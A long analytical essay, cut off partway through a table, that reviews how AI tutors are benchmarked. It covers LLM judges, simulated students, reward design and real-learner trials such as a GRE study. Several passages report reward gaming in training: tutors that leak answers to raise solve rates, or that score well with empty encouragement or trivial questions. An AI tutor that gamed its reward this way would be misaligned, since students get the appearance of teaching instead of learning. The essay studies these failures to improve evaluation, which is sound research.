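| Ability | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest label | Best accuracy by any team | Best macro F1 by any team |
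|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the mistake | 73.6% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| Shows where it is | 58.1% | 76.8% | 59.8% |
| Gives useful guidance | 53.1% | 70.5% | 58.3% |
| Makes the next step clear | 49.2% | 75.6% | 70.9% |

The systems were weakest on guidance, which is arguably central to tutoring. Much of the difficulty came from the middle label, "to some extent". When the organisers merged it with "yes", the best macro F1 for guidance rose to 78.6%.

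People did not agree perfectly either. Their agreement had a kappa of about 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 82.5% of the time, kappa is 0.65. Researchers usually call that substantial agreement, but careful readers still disagree on many replies, and no scorer can match labels that people can't reproduce.

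In the conversation that caused teams the most trouble, a family of seven shares 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and "each person gets the same number of each dessert". The student works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies each, then objects that these numbers are not the same. GPT-4 told the student that 6, 9 and 3 was correct, and the annotators marked it "no" on all four abilities. The human expert said the answer should be 18, and the annotators marked that reply "yes" for showing where the mistake was. Most teachers would presumably accept 6, 9 and 3. The labels make sense only if the tutor's job was to find a mistake, and the labelling scheme assumed that every conversation contained one.

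Agreement looks better in other benchmarks, though the tasks differ. Srinivasa and colleagues asked three experts to rate each of 2,475 TutorBench criteria. The experts agreed with each other at 0.75 and the judge agreed with them at 0.78, so the judge was about as reliable as one typical expert. On the most heavily weighted criteria, the judge scored 0.82 against the experts' majority vote, while the best single expert scored 0.91. That expert had an advantage because their own vote counted toward the majority.

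KMP-Bench is a set of school mathematics dialogues written by language models. Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each reply with a reference reply and judge it a win, a tie or a loss on several criteria. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 89.8% of the time. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash had also generated most of the teaching material in the dialogues, so if it tends to overrate certain explanations, that bias could affect both the reference replies and the verdicts. It showed no obvious favouritism towards its own replies, which scored 41.1%, behind GPT-4o (48.2%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (72.5%).

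If a judge gets a random 20% of pass/fail decisions wrong, a model that meets 60% of the criteria appears to meet 56%, and one that meets 50% still appears to meet 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, but their order stays the same. Mistakes that depend on which model wrote the reply are worse because they can change the order.

Mistakes of the second kind appeared in the 2025 competition. Across all the teams' systems, predictions differed from the human labels for 42% of replies by the small Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those by human experts, but only 20% of GPT-4's and 18% of Phi-3's. Phi-3's replies were often incoherent and easy to mark down. Expert teachers' replies were among the hardest to score, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to find models that teach like them. The best system for guessing which tutor wrote a reply was right 97% of the time, far better than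 any system did at judging guidance. Knowing that each tutor appeared only once per conversation helped some teams, but the replies clearly contain plenty of stylistic cues that a judge could react to.

Newer judges may be better. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026 version) compared GPT-5.4 with three doctoral students who had tutored mathematics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.4 scored 0.833 for spotting when a tutor gave support after a struggle, but only 0.674 for spotting when a tutor pushed a student to think harder. The annotators also agreed less about the second kind of move (kappa 0.591, against 0.651).

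### When to help and when to hold back

Many benchmarks penalise a tutor for giving away the answer, whatever the student needs. KMP-Bench scores six kinds of teaching separately, including explaining and "modelling" (demonstrating a method). LearnLM-2.0-Flash won 77.3% of comparisons on challenging the student and 73.5% on questioning. It won 42.7% on explaining and only 24.9% on modelling, where GPT-4o won 57.5%. A benchmark that scored only questions and hints would give LearnLM a high score despite its weakness at demonstrating methods.

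*TutorMoments* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, measures how a tutor chooses between helping and holding back. It uses 462 text transcripts of real one-to-one mathematics sessions with US pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked more than 1,500 moments when the tutor had to choose between scaffolding and pushing for rigour, which means asking the pupil to do harder thinking. Several teachers labelled each moment, and the majority decided which move it called for.

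The software then cuts the transcript at that moment, and a language model takes over as tutor for five turns, with another language model playing the student. In Ai2's example, a pupil has said "four fourths" and the tutor has asked what 4/4 means. The real tutor then stated the rule that the same number over the same number equals 1, and the pupil answered "one whole" to one fraction after another. The AI tutor instead asked the pupil to imagine a pizza cut into four pieces, which an automatic classifier labelled as scaffolding. The benchmark uses the classifier's labels to calculate three scores: how often the tutor scaffolds when scaffolding is needed, how often it pushes for rigour when rigour is needed, and how often it avoids helping too much.

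Ai2 tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the prompt just told them to use what they knew about good tutoring, the models tended to help too much and rarely pushed students to think harder. Every model scored higher when the prompt explained the trade-off, though scores still differed widely. Even with that prompt, the models relied heavily on asking students to explain their answers. Human tutors used more varied moves and were much more likely to let a student work alone for a while.

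The human tutors in the transcripts scored 0.458 for scaffolding, 0.182 for rigour and 0.496 for avoiding excess help. All three scores are below the models' scores with the fuller prompt and around the models' range with the plain one. The teachers who chose the moments were looking for places where the tutoring could have been improved, so the comparison doesn't show that the models teach better.

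This effect can be large. For example, a tutor might make 100 decisions and get 80 right. If reviewers mark all 20 mistakes and 10 of the good decisions, the tutor scores 10 out of 30, or 33%. A model that gets 60% of all decisions right would score about 60% on the same 30 moments, almost twice the tutor's score, despite being clearly worse. To compare them fairly, Ai2 would need a random sample of all moments, including the many that reviewers didn't mark.

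The rigour scores are also the least certain. Only 260 of the labelled moments called for rigour, compared with 738 for scaffolding, and Ai2 says its scoring detects pushes for rigour less reliably.

### Prompts that describe the marking scheme

The fuller TutorMoments prompt gave each model a rough description of what the scorer was looking for. MathTutorBench has a similar pair of prompts, one simple and one that lists behaviours such as asking guiding questions. Switching from the simple prompt to the detailed one raised GPT-4o's win rate from 50% to 82% but LearnLM's only from 64% to 68%, so which model looks like the better tutor depends on the prompt. KMP-Bench goes further by specifying which teaching principle the model's next reply should follow, so the model never has to work out whether the student needs a challenge or an explanation.

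Anyone who builds a tutoring product will write a detailed prompt, so a score without one understates what the product can do. A prompt that describes good tutoring in general is a fair test of a model, but naming the right move for the next turn removes the hardest part of the job, and a developer won't know in advance which move each student needs. Ai2 published results for both of its prompts, so readers can see what a model does by default and how much instructions change it.

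Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks use different prompts. LearnLM and GPT-4o can swap ranks when only the prompt changes, so a small difference between two models tested on different benchmarks is weak evidence that one is the better tutor.

### Judging whole conversations

A tutor's reply may look weak on its own but make sense a few messages later. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, a 2025 study, had educators compare human and AI tutors without knowing which was which. The educators saw only part of each dialogue and were told to focus on the progress made in that part. They found human tutors less concise, even though the human tutors used fewer words. The researchers suggest that human tutors may start slowly and speed up later, in the part the educators did not see.

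For *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, a 2025 Google report, 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios. Each talked to two unnamed models, one after the other. A second group of 206 experts then read the 1,333 pairs of complete conversations and chose the better tutor in each pair. Leaving out ties, they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its match-ups.

To rank five models from such pairs, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tutor a strength and assumes that:

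chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Gemini beat ChatGPT-4o 61% of the time, which corresponds to about 1.6 times the strength. It beat GPT-4o, an older version of ChatGPT-4o, 82% of the time, which corresponds to about 4.6 times the strength.

The educators who had played students rated Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally helpful for reaching their learning goals, while the experts who read the same conversations ranked Gemini clearly first. After talking to ChatGPT-4o, one educator wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was no good as a tutor. If trained educators find the easier tutor just as helpful when playing a student, real students probably give higher ratings to tutors that do the work for them.

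Google ran the comparison and its own model won, but the judges did not know which model was which, and all the models had the same interface and instructions. The greater limitation is cost, because every new model needs hundreds of new conversations with paid educators. The models in this comparison date from spring 2025 or earlier. The results also depend on experts' opinions of good teaching. The comparison could not measure learning, because the educators only pretended not to know the subject.

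Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, automated the judging of whole conversations in their benchmark, TeachArena. It has 354 tasks in three stages. In the first stage, a model makes a teacher's decision from evidence. For example, two students both scored 3 out of 10, but one had failed the same problem five times without revising his work, while the other was improving by using hints and correcting himself. The right decision is to intervene with the first student and leave the second alone.

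In the second stage, the model tutors a simulated student through a full conversation. One student believes that a positive medical test means a 99% chance of disease. The test detects 99% of cases, but only 1% of people have the disease and 5% of healthy people also test positive. Out of 10,000 people, 99 with the disease and 495 without it test positive, so the chance is 99/594, or one in six. In the conversation the researchers analyse, the student works this out, so a judge that checked only the final answer would record a success.

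TeachArena's judges separately assess each tutor message, the conversation as a whole, and what the student showed they understood without being told. In one conversation, they credited the tutor's opening, which calmed an anxious student and asked for a count of true and false positives. They marked down a later message in which the tutor explained that most positive results are false, because the student should have drawn that conclusion. The conversation also ended before the tutor tried the idea in a new setting. The student got no credit for agreeing with something the tutor had just said.

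The third stage takes place on a simulated course website. In one task, an economics instructor asks for new practice material based on last year's exam. The model has to revise a particular set of slides, write a new quiz and only then notify the class. The site also contains an easier-to-find quiz on the wrong topics. GLM-5.1 wrote plausible material but left the assigned slides unchanged. This stage tests a teaching assistant's administrative work as much as tutoring, so a weak score is poor evidence of how a model talks to students.

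Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score of 17 models, with 0.930 for decisions, 0.773 for tutoring and 0.704 for course work. Rankings changed a lot between stages. GPT-5.5 came fourth in course work and 16th in tutoring, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in tutoring and 12th in course work. Chen and colleagues treat these changes as evidence that judgement, tutoring and course work are distinct abilities. They probably are, but a tiny change in the scoring could move a model several places in the tutoring ranking, because all 17 tutoring scores lie between 0.683 and 0.773 and five models are within 0.002 of each other.

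### Students who don't play along

Most benchmarks assume a student who answers the tutor's questions. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 9,490 chats from nine datasets. A language model rated how much support each tutor message offered without giving the answer. It also rated how far the student took up that support, from −1 (ignores the tutor's lead) to 1 (follows it fully).

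Average uptake ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in the four benchmark datasets, including 0.76 in one that consisted of real students talking to human tutors. In chats between university students and two AI tutors that had instructions to guide them, it was 0.30 and 0.36, and with two ordinary chatbots it was about zero. Students seem to find it harder to ignore a person's question than a chatbot's, although the groups also differed in age and subject.

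The uptake ratings are less reliable than the support ratings. The judge correctly distinguished high support from low in 93.8% of a sample that people had already labelled, but two people who checked its uptake ratings agreed with only 78.9% of them, and not always with each other. The difference between 0.76 and 0.30 is too large for this disagreement to explain.

A student can have good reason to ignore a tutor's question. Neagu and colleagues give the example of a student who has worked on a problem for hours and now needs a direct answer. A rubric that forbids answers would mark down the tutor for giving one, because the chat doesn't show the hours of work. The researchers recommend that benchmarks include background such as how long a student has been working and what they have already tried.

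Other students want the work done for them. In TeachArena, 15 of the 17 models scored lowest when tutoring the simulated student who cooperates but keeps asking for shortcuts or confirmation. The average score was 0.702 with this student and 0.757 with the others. A benchmark that scores a single reply cannot detect this problem fully, because a tutor may refuse one request for the answer and then give it on the fourth.

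Adak and colleagues separate two kinds of answer leakage. In the first, the tutor gives away the solution because it is trying to be helpful. In the second, it does so because the student presses for the answer, and researchers have to apply that pressure to test for it. The paper also cites SafeTutors, a 2026 benchmark of pedagogical safety, as part of a move to look beyond whether a tutor is correct. A pressure test needs a control, because a tutor that refuses everything would pass. It should also include students who have good reason to ask for the answer, and score whether the tutor can tell them apart from those who don't.

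## Simulated students and training on stand-in measures

A simulated student is a language model that plays the learner so that developers can test or train a tutor without real students. TeachArena tests whole conversations this way, and Ai2's TutorMoments uses a simulated student to continue a real session. Training a tutor takes far more conversations than a developer could arrange with people.

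A developer can also test two tutors on a simulated student in the same starting state by saving that state, running a conversation with the first tutor, then restoring the state and running one with the second. Repeating both conversations many times averages out the randomness in the replies. A real student who has heard one tutor explain 1/4 + 2/3 cannot return to the state they were in before the explanation, so trials with real students need two groups that are alike on average.

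Repeating a simulation reduces only random error, though. If simulated students learn from explanations that teach real students nothing, ten thousand runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of how much real students learn.

### How to build a learner and compute a gain

The simplest simulated student is a language model prompted to act like a child who struggles with fractions. But the model can add fractions, so it may not behave like that child. *BEAGLE*, which describes a more elaborate simulator, uses the term "competency bias" for models' tendency to go straight for the correct answer, whereas novices struggle and try again erratically. Developers add constraints to counter this.

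One is a profile. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tried a version that rated the student low, neutral or high on each of five personality traits. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) adds a memory that can lose what it has stored. Developers can also give the model a student's past answers, or condense them into an estimate of ability. Item response theory, a standard method in testing, places ability and question difficulty on one scale:

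chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A student of ability 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 1. The developer then makes the simulated student answer correctly at about those rates.

To learn, the simulated student also needs a rule for how its knowledge changes. Knowledge tracing estimates from a student's answers which skills the student has mastered. In the classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, each skill has a probability of mastery that rises with practice. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of already knowing how to add fractions, and each tutoring step gives a student who doesn't know a 15% chance of learning. After five steps, the chance of mastery is 1 − 0.7 × 0.85⁵, or 69%. If students who have the skill answer incorrectly 10% of the time and students without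 it guess correctly 20% of the time, the expected test score rises 27 points, from 41% to 68%.

The developer chose the 15% in that example, and with 5% the gain would be 11 points. If the rate doesn't depend on what the tutor writes, every tutor produces the same gain. If the developer sets a higher rate for hints than for worked solutions, tutors that give hints will show larger gains because of that choice. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulator's validity depends on explicitly stating what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes. This makes the assumptions visible, but checking them requires data from students.

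Alternatively, the developer can use the language model itself as the learner. The model takes a test, talks to the tutor, and takes a second test with the conversation still in its input. The gain is the increase in its share of correct answers, measured over many attempts. The developer doesn't have to choose a learning rate, but the model may have been able to solve the problems from the start, so a gain may only mean that it stopped imitating a student who couldn't. If the tutor gave the answer, the model can also copy it from the conversation.

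Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues found in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* that small knowledge-tracing models predicted students' answers better than language models did. One sensible design for a simulated student would therefore use a knowledge-tracing model to decide whether the student answers correctly and a language model to write the reply.

### Which behaviours match real students

Scarlatos and colleagues compared simulated students with real ones using about 1,900 chats between middle-school students and human tutors on Eedi. For each student reply, the simulator read the real conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply, which the researchers compared with the student's. Some simulators were large models with a prompt, and others were small Llama models that the researchers trained on real students' messages.

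| How often the simulated reply matched the real one | GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | Small Llama model trained on student messages |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message, such as answering or asking for information | 50% | 68% |
| Correct when the student was correct, wrong when the student was wrong | 59% | 58% |
| Same mistake, when the student had made one | 2% | 5% |

The prompted model's result in the second row overstates how well it simulated students. It mostly gave correct answers, as the real students did, so it scored well without identifying when a student would fail. It also asked for information too often and chatted too little.

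Training a simulated student on real messages helped it match students' writing style. Real students averaged 4.11 words per message, the trained model 2.28, and a prompted model that had seen an example conversation 10.89. When a tutor said the student could now enter the answer, the real student wrote "yes", while one prompted model wrote a punctuated sentence that thanked the tutor and gave the letter of the answer.

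None of the simulators was good at reproducing a particular student's mistakes, which a tutor needs to find. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in the same conversation, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake only 19% of the time. Real students also differed, with some terse, some talkative and some persistently helpless, while each simulator wrote in much the same way whichever student it was simulating. A perfect score is impossible because a second real student in the same conversation would often make a different mistake too, and nobody knows how high a good simulator could score.

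The researchers also estimated how much each reply changed the student's apparent mastery. They sorted the changes into five equal groups and scored each simulated reply by how close its group was to the real reply's group. The prompted model scored 0.81 and the trained one 0.88, but a simulator that always landed in the middle group would score 0.70. The estimates for the real and simulated replies also used the same real conversation up to the last message. These scores are therefore weak evidence that simulated students learn as real ones do.

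People who talk to simulated students sometimes find them convincing. For *GeoDial* (2026), a set of geometry tutoring conversations, annotators rated the simulated student's realism after each conversation, and the average was 4.52 out of 5. But according to Adak and colleagues, teachers in a 2025 study by Martynova and colleagues, *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, found the simulated students' attentiveness, language, emotions and consistency unrealistic. A high rating like GeoDial's means that a student could plausibly have written the messages, which is much easier to achieve than predicting what a given student will write.

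### Why the response to help matters more

A simulator can sound nothing like a child and still be useful for choosing between tutors, provided that it learns more from the tutor that teaches real children more. Adak and colleagues call this interventional fidelity, meaning that the simulated learner changes after different tutor actions as a real learner would. Here are some invented gains, in points on an unaided test:

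| | After a worked solution | After a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 4 | 8 |
| Simulator that writes like a child | 20 | 12 |
| Simulator that writes like an adult | 10 | 20 |

The adult-sounding simulator exaggerates both gains but picks the right tutor. The childlike one would lead a developer to choose the wrong one.

Language models simulating students probably respond to help too well. A model processes every word of a long explanation, while a tired 12-year-old may skip to the end. Neagu and colleagues found that students talking to AI tutors followed the tutor's lead much less than students in the benchmark datasets did, so testing with a simulator that follows every hint will overrate a tutor that relies on questions. Adak and colleagues list similar hazards, including feigned confusion and knowledge that the student was not supposed to have. Each makes the tutor look better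 than it is. For example, a simulated student that states its assigned misconception spares the tutor the work of diagnosing it.

The test on Eedi chats could not measure how simulated students respond to different kinds of help, because every simulated reply answered the message the tutor had really sent, and nobody knows what the student would have written after a different one. To measure this, researchers need to take trials that randomly gave real students different kinds of help and put simulated students through the same conditions. The Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues would be a hard case, because a language model with worked solutions in its input would probably do better on both the practice problems and the exam, whereas the students did better only in practice.

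Tools for checking whether simulated learners reproduce real learners' behaviour are only beginning to appear. *EvalConvoLearn* (Moreau-Pernet, 2026) presents an open-source framework for this, which Moreau-Pernet describes as the first open one.

### A simulated month of tutoring

EduClaw-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, follows a tutor and a simulated learner for 30 days. According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, the learners come from real knowledge-tracing data (records of which questions students got right and wrong over time). The benchmark tests models, including GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen models, together with the agent software around them. Almost none of these combinations kept up strong tutoring for the whole period, which requires remembering what the learner has mastered, spacing out practice and sticking to a strategy.

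Many of these failures would matter even if the simulated learner were unrealistic. A tutor that forgets on day 20 what a student mastered on day 5 has a defect that a single-reply benchmark such as TutorBench would never reveal. A trial with real students, like the one in Taipei, can take months, so simulating a month of tutoring is a practical way to find such defects before students encounter them.

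The results cannot show how much a real student would learn in that month. Answer histories help a developer estimate what a student knows and how quickly scores rise with practice. They are much less useful for predicting how the student would react to one explanation rather than another, because they mostly record answers and not the help that came before them. A simulated learner can also use the tutor every day, whereas many children in the reading-tutor trials never logged on.

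Small errors in the simulator also build up over 30 days. Suppose real students lose 3% of an unpractised skill each day and simulated students lose 5%. After 30 days, real students keep 40% of the skill and simulated students keep 21%. The benchmark would then overstate the value of regular review and favour tutors that schedule a lot of it.

*To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites evidence that simulated learners drift from their assigned profiles over long interactions. If a struggling student starts to behave like a capable one, a tutor that keeps its original strategy will look as if it has stopped adapting. This is less of a worry if a separate model tracks the learner's knowledge and the language model only writes the messages.

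Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *LongTutor*, avoid part of the problem by building a long-term benchmark from real, expert-annotated learning logs. According to Adak and colleagues, it separates finding evidence in a student's history, diagnosing what the student knows now, and adapting the teaching. Developers can therefore see whether a tutor failed because it missed the evidence or misread it. But the logs are fixed, so they cannot show how a student would have responded to the tutor's teaching.

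### What happens when a stand-in becomes the target

Developers can also use simulated students to train tutors through reinforcement learning. The tutor model writes several replies, a program gives each a numerical reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Over many conversations, the model learns to produce whatever earns reward, whether or not it is good teaching.

A natural reward is the solve rate, the share of simulated students who get the problem right after the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used simulated students in this way in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025). Adak and colleagues report that pushing the solve rate up increased answer leakage, while stricter rewards for good teaching lowered the share of problems that students completed in the short term. The first result is expected, since the quickest way to get a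 correct answer from a student is to give it to them. The second is harder to interpret. Students who finish fewer problems may be doing more of the thinking, or they may have an unhelpful tutor, and the solve rate looks the same in both cases.

Suppose a developer scores each reply with a mixture of the two aims:

reward = (1 − w) × chance that the student solves the problem + w × non-leakage score

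The non-leakage score is 1 if the reply reveals none of the solution and 0 if it contains the full solution. The developer chooses the weight w. The student was asked for 1/4 + 2/3 and answered 3/7. The figures below are invented.

| Reply | Chance of solving | Non-leakage score | Reward, w = 0.1 | Reward, w = 0.4 | Reward, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the full solution | 0.95 | 0 | **0.86** | 0.57 | 0.19 |
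| Names the mistake and asks for a common denominator | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.71 | **0.74** | 0.78 |
| Asks whether 3/7 is bigger or smaller than 2/3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.64 | **0.88** |
| Says "Keep trying!" | 0.20 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The full solution scores highest when w is below about 0.24, the reply that names the mistake when w is between about 0.24 and 0.6, and the question about size when w is above 0.6. The student and the replies stay the same, so the developer's choice of w determines what the tutor learns to do.

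At w = 0.8, "Keep trying!" ranks second, ahead of a reply that would help many students. A tutor can score well on this reward without saying anything useful, much as it can raise the solve rate by giving away the answer. No value of w is correct in itself. To choose one well, the developer has to know which replies leave real students better able to add fractions the following week.

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues rewarded each reply for its teaching quality and for the probability, as predicted by a student model, that the student's next answer would be correct. Because each message gets its own reward, there is no need to work out which message led to a success at the end of the dialogue. Adak and colleagues say in their introduction that this trains tutors on "actual learning outcomes", which seems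 too generous, because the reward is a prediction about a single answer.

A tutor could also raise that prediction by asking easier questions. After the mistake with 3/7, nearly every student can answer "What is 3 × 4?", but fewer can answer "What should we do with the denominators?" The reward for teaching quality should discourage trivial questions, but only if the model that assigns it gives them low scores.

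*Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (2026) combines a reward for each message with one for the whole conversation. The researchers estimate the conversation reward by running many possible continuations with a simulated student and checking the outcomes. They report a better balance between teaching principles and effectiveness than other methods achieved. The conversation reward discourages a tutor from focusing on the student's next answer at the expense of later ones. But effectiveness is still measured with simulated students, so the method depends even more on how those students respond to help.

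Scarlatos and colleagues trained simulated students on one of their measures at a time and found that some measures were more misleading stand-ins than others. Rewarding similarity of meaning to real messages raised that score slightly, from 0.742 to 0.745, but the overlap in actual words fell from 0.316 to 0.296. Rewarding the right mix of correct and incorrect answers improved that score but gave the worst results on most others. Rewarding realistic changes in knowledge improved that score and several others. The differences are small and come from a fifth of the test conversations, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large it would be for a tutor.

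### Checks that training cannot influence

The basic defence is to judge the tutor by something that played no part in its training. If one language model plays the student, supplies the reward and grades the finished tutor, its blind spots affect all three steps. The tutor may have learned to write the kind of explanation this model responds to, and the final grade will then make the training look successful. Adak and colleagues warn that even a separate checking model can share biases with the reward model or the simulator. A model from another developer is a better judge than the same model, and experienced teachers who read a sample of conversations are better still.

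Developers should repeat the independent check throughout training. If the reward and the teachers' ratings rise together, the reward is probably still useful. If the reward keeps rising while the ratings level off or fall, the tutor has started to exploit the reward. The developer should then go back to an earlier version or change the reward. Testing the tutor with a different simulated student, such as one that ignores questions or demands the answer, can reveal habits that only worked on the original one.

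None of these checks measures learning, so developers also need to test tutors with real students. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thorough randomised comparisons before any wide release, and the Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues is one example. If the current tutor leaves 60% of students able to solve the next problem alone, and the simulator predicts 65% for the new one, detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 1,470 students per group. That is realistic for a company with many users but difficult for a small research team. A smaller number of students should also take an unaided test a week or more later, because next-problem success is another measure that a tutor can be trained to raise.

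The same data can test the simulator. If the simulator ranks five versions of a tutor in much the same order as real students' results do, a developer has some reason to trust its assessment of a sixth. That trust should end when the sixth version does something new, such as refusing to answer or tutoring by voice, because the earlier comparisons did not cover how students respond to such changes.

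## Benchmarks scored by real learning, and the data they need

A benchmark can also score AI tutors by how much real students learn from them. StudentBench, which Northcutt and colleagues released in September 2026, does this with 2,383 adults and the GRE. Experts rated the same tutors' teaching materials, so the study offers a rare chance to check whether students learn more from tutors that experts rate highly.

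### An hour of tutoring for the GRE

Most participants were aged 18 to 24. The researchers recruited them through Handshake, a careers platform for students, whose AI division ran and paid for the study. Each participant took two unaided tests in either mathematics (the Quantitative section) or reading and vocabulary (Verbal). Between the tests, they spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or, in the control group, watching unrelated videos.

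Thirteen AI tutors, ranging from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5, taught each section. Each tutor read the student's first test, including the wrong answers and the time spent on every question. It then planned the hour, wrote practice problems with an answer key, and taught by typed chat. The researchers kept the instructions short so the results would depend mostly on the models. The human tutors had written GRE questions for the test's maker or the test-preparation company Kaplan, or had taught the GRE for at least five years. They saw the same first test and taught over live video.

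| Section | AI tutor minus control | Human tutor minus control | AI tutor minus human tutor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 6.86 points | 6.27 points | 0.88 (−1.80 to 3.56) |
| Verbal | 5.47 points | 7.52 points | −2.19 (−4.31 to −0.07) |
| Both | 6.15 points | 7.04 points | −0.58 (−2.18 to 1.03) |

The researchers adjusted the last column for which form of the test came first, so it does not exactly equal the difference between the other two. Over both sections, an hour with an AI tutor led to about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27 than an hour of videos. The gap between AI and human tutors was about a sixth of a question.

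Only the Verbal interval crosses the equivalence margin of about 4 points. It also lies entirely below zero, which is some evidence that human tutors taught verbal questions better. However, Northcutt and colleagues' test of whether the gap between human and AI tutors differed between the sections was inconclusive, so the data don't establish that AI matches humans at maths but not at reading.

The Quantitative result is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers compared raw gains, grouping students by their human tutor and not adjusting for starting scores, they could not show equivalence in either section.

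The combined result has a different weakness. Only nine human tutors taught each section, and 86 students took part in both sections, which linked some tutors' students to each other. The 140 human sessions therefore formed just seven independent groups, one of which contained 102 sessions. The estimate of uncertainty had 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, meaning roughly that it rested on one or two independent comparisons, so it can easily be too small. But a rougher calculation that treats every session as independent gives an interval of about −2.8 to 1.6, which is still inside the margin. Equivalence also held when the researchers left out the students who took both sections, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. The finding of equivalence is probably right for these tutors and this margin.

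The abstract also reports that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of the seven GRE topics. This comparison is weak because the "best" tutor in each topic is the one with the highest of 13 noisy averages. Even if all 13 tutors were equally good, we would expect the highest average to be about 1.7 standard errors above their true average.

The study also lacked a delayed test and a group that practised alone. It can't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the medium, because the human tutors spoke and shared a screen while the AI tutors typed. The company that ran and funded the study had an interest in a striking result, though it has published the data and code for others to check.

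The researchers dropped 186 sessions because the student had barely used the AI tutor, for example by sending fewer than three messages. This could have favoured AI, but restoring nearly all of the sessions changed the gap with human tutors only from −0.58 to −0.43 points, so the exclusions did not produce the result.

### What a point of learning costs

Northcutt and colleagues propose reporting the cost of each percentage point of learning gain. The cheapest tutor ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and cost about 6.7 cents in computing per session. Its students gained 12.7 points, so each point cost about half a cent. Students with human tutors gained 15.6 points at $75 an hour, or $4.81 per point, which is 918 times as much.

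Those figures are the cost divided by the whole gain, but the control group gained 7.8 points without a tutor. If we count only the gain above the control group, adjusted for starting scores, a point costs about 1.3 cents with Gemma and $10.60 with a human tutor. The cost per point more than doubles for both, while the ratio between them falls only to about 840. The $75 is a rate that one test-preparation company published in 2018, not what the study paid its tutors. The 6.7 cents excludes the cost of building the software and of any adult who supervises students using it.

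Gemma's equivalence to human tutors is also marginal. The interval for the difference runs from −3.93 to 1.75 points, just inside the margin of 4.09. A tutor 3.9 points worse than the human tutors would add less than half as much over the control group as they did. Gemma was one of six AI tutors that passed an individual equivalence test, and the researchers ran twelve of these tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

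Price was a poor predictor of how much students learned. Students gained 15.7 points with GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $21.24 per session, and 14.3 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cost about a twentieth as much. The 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Reply speed, messages and practice

The study also linked the speed of the AI's replies to learning in three steps. In 1,137 Quantitative sessions, Northcutt and colleagues compared students who had the same tutor and test form and similar starting scores. Students who waited ten seconds longer for each reply sent 5.19 fewer messages. Students who sent ten more messages answered 0.52 more practice problems correctly on the first attempt, and students who answered ten more problems correctly gained 5.62 more points. All three links were statistically significant.

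Multiplied together, the links are tiny:

(5.19 / 10) × 0.52 × (5.62 / 10) ≈ 0.15 points

Even if every link were causal, replying ten seconds faster would add about 0.15 points to a student's learning gain, compared with the 6.86-point advantage of having an AI tutor at all. The last link may not be causal either, since a student who is learning quickly will get more practice problems right and also do better on the test.

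The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They ran 276 tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, and chose which measures to display after comparing them. None of the three links was significant in the Verbal section. The researchers also split the hour in half to check that messages came before the practice they seemed to encourage. In that check, the link between early messages and later correct practice in the Quantitative section was no longer significant (p = 0.091).

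Faster tutors did not teach more on average. GPT-5.5 Pro took a median of 31 seconds to reply and its students sent the fewest messages, but it had the second-highest learning gain. GPT-5.4 mini replied in 1.9 seconds and ranked ninth of 12. Across the 12 tutors that taught both sections, reply time had a rank correlation of −0.007 with learning gain. The number of student messages had a rank correlation of 0.203, so it would have been a poor guide to which tutor taught best.

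### Tutors that looked better did not measurably teach more

In a second study, 51 GRE experts compared pairs of lesson plans that different AI tutors had written for the same student, without knowing which model wrote which plan. Across 2,028 reviews, they judged, among other things, whether the plan addressed the student's mistakes and whether the practice problems were correct and suitably hard. Anthropic's models did well, particularly the Opus family.

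Northcutt and colleagues also scored the tutoring conversations with six automatic rules. A session got credit for each behaviour that appeared in it, such as asking the student to explain, inviting an early attempt, or checking the student's reasoning. The table shows the average score and learning gain for some of the tutors.

| Tutor | Average share of the six behaviours present | Learning gain, in points |
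|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 |
| Opus 4.8, at its extra-high reasoning setting | 87% | 16.0 |
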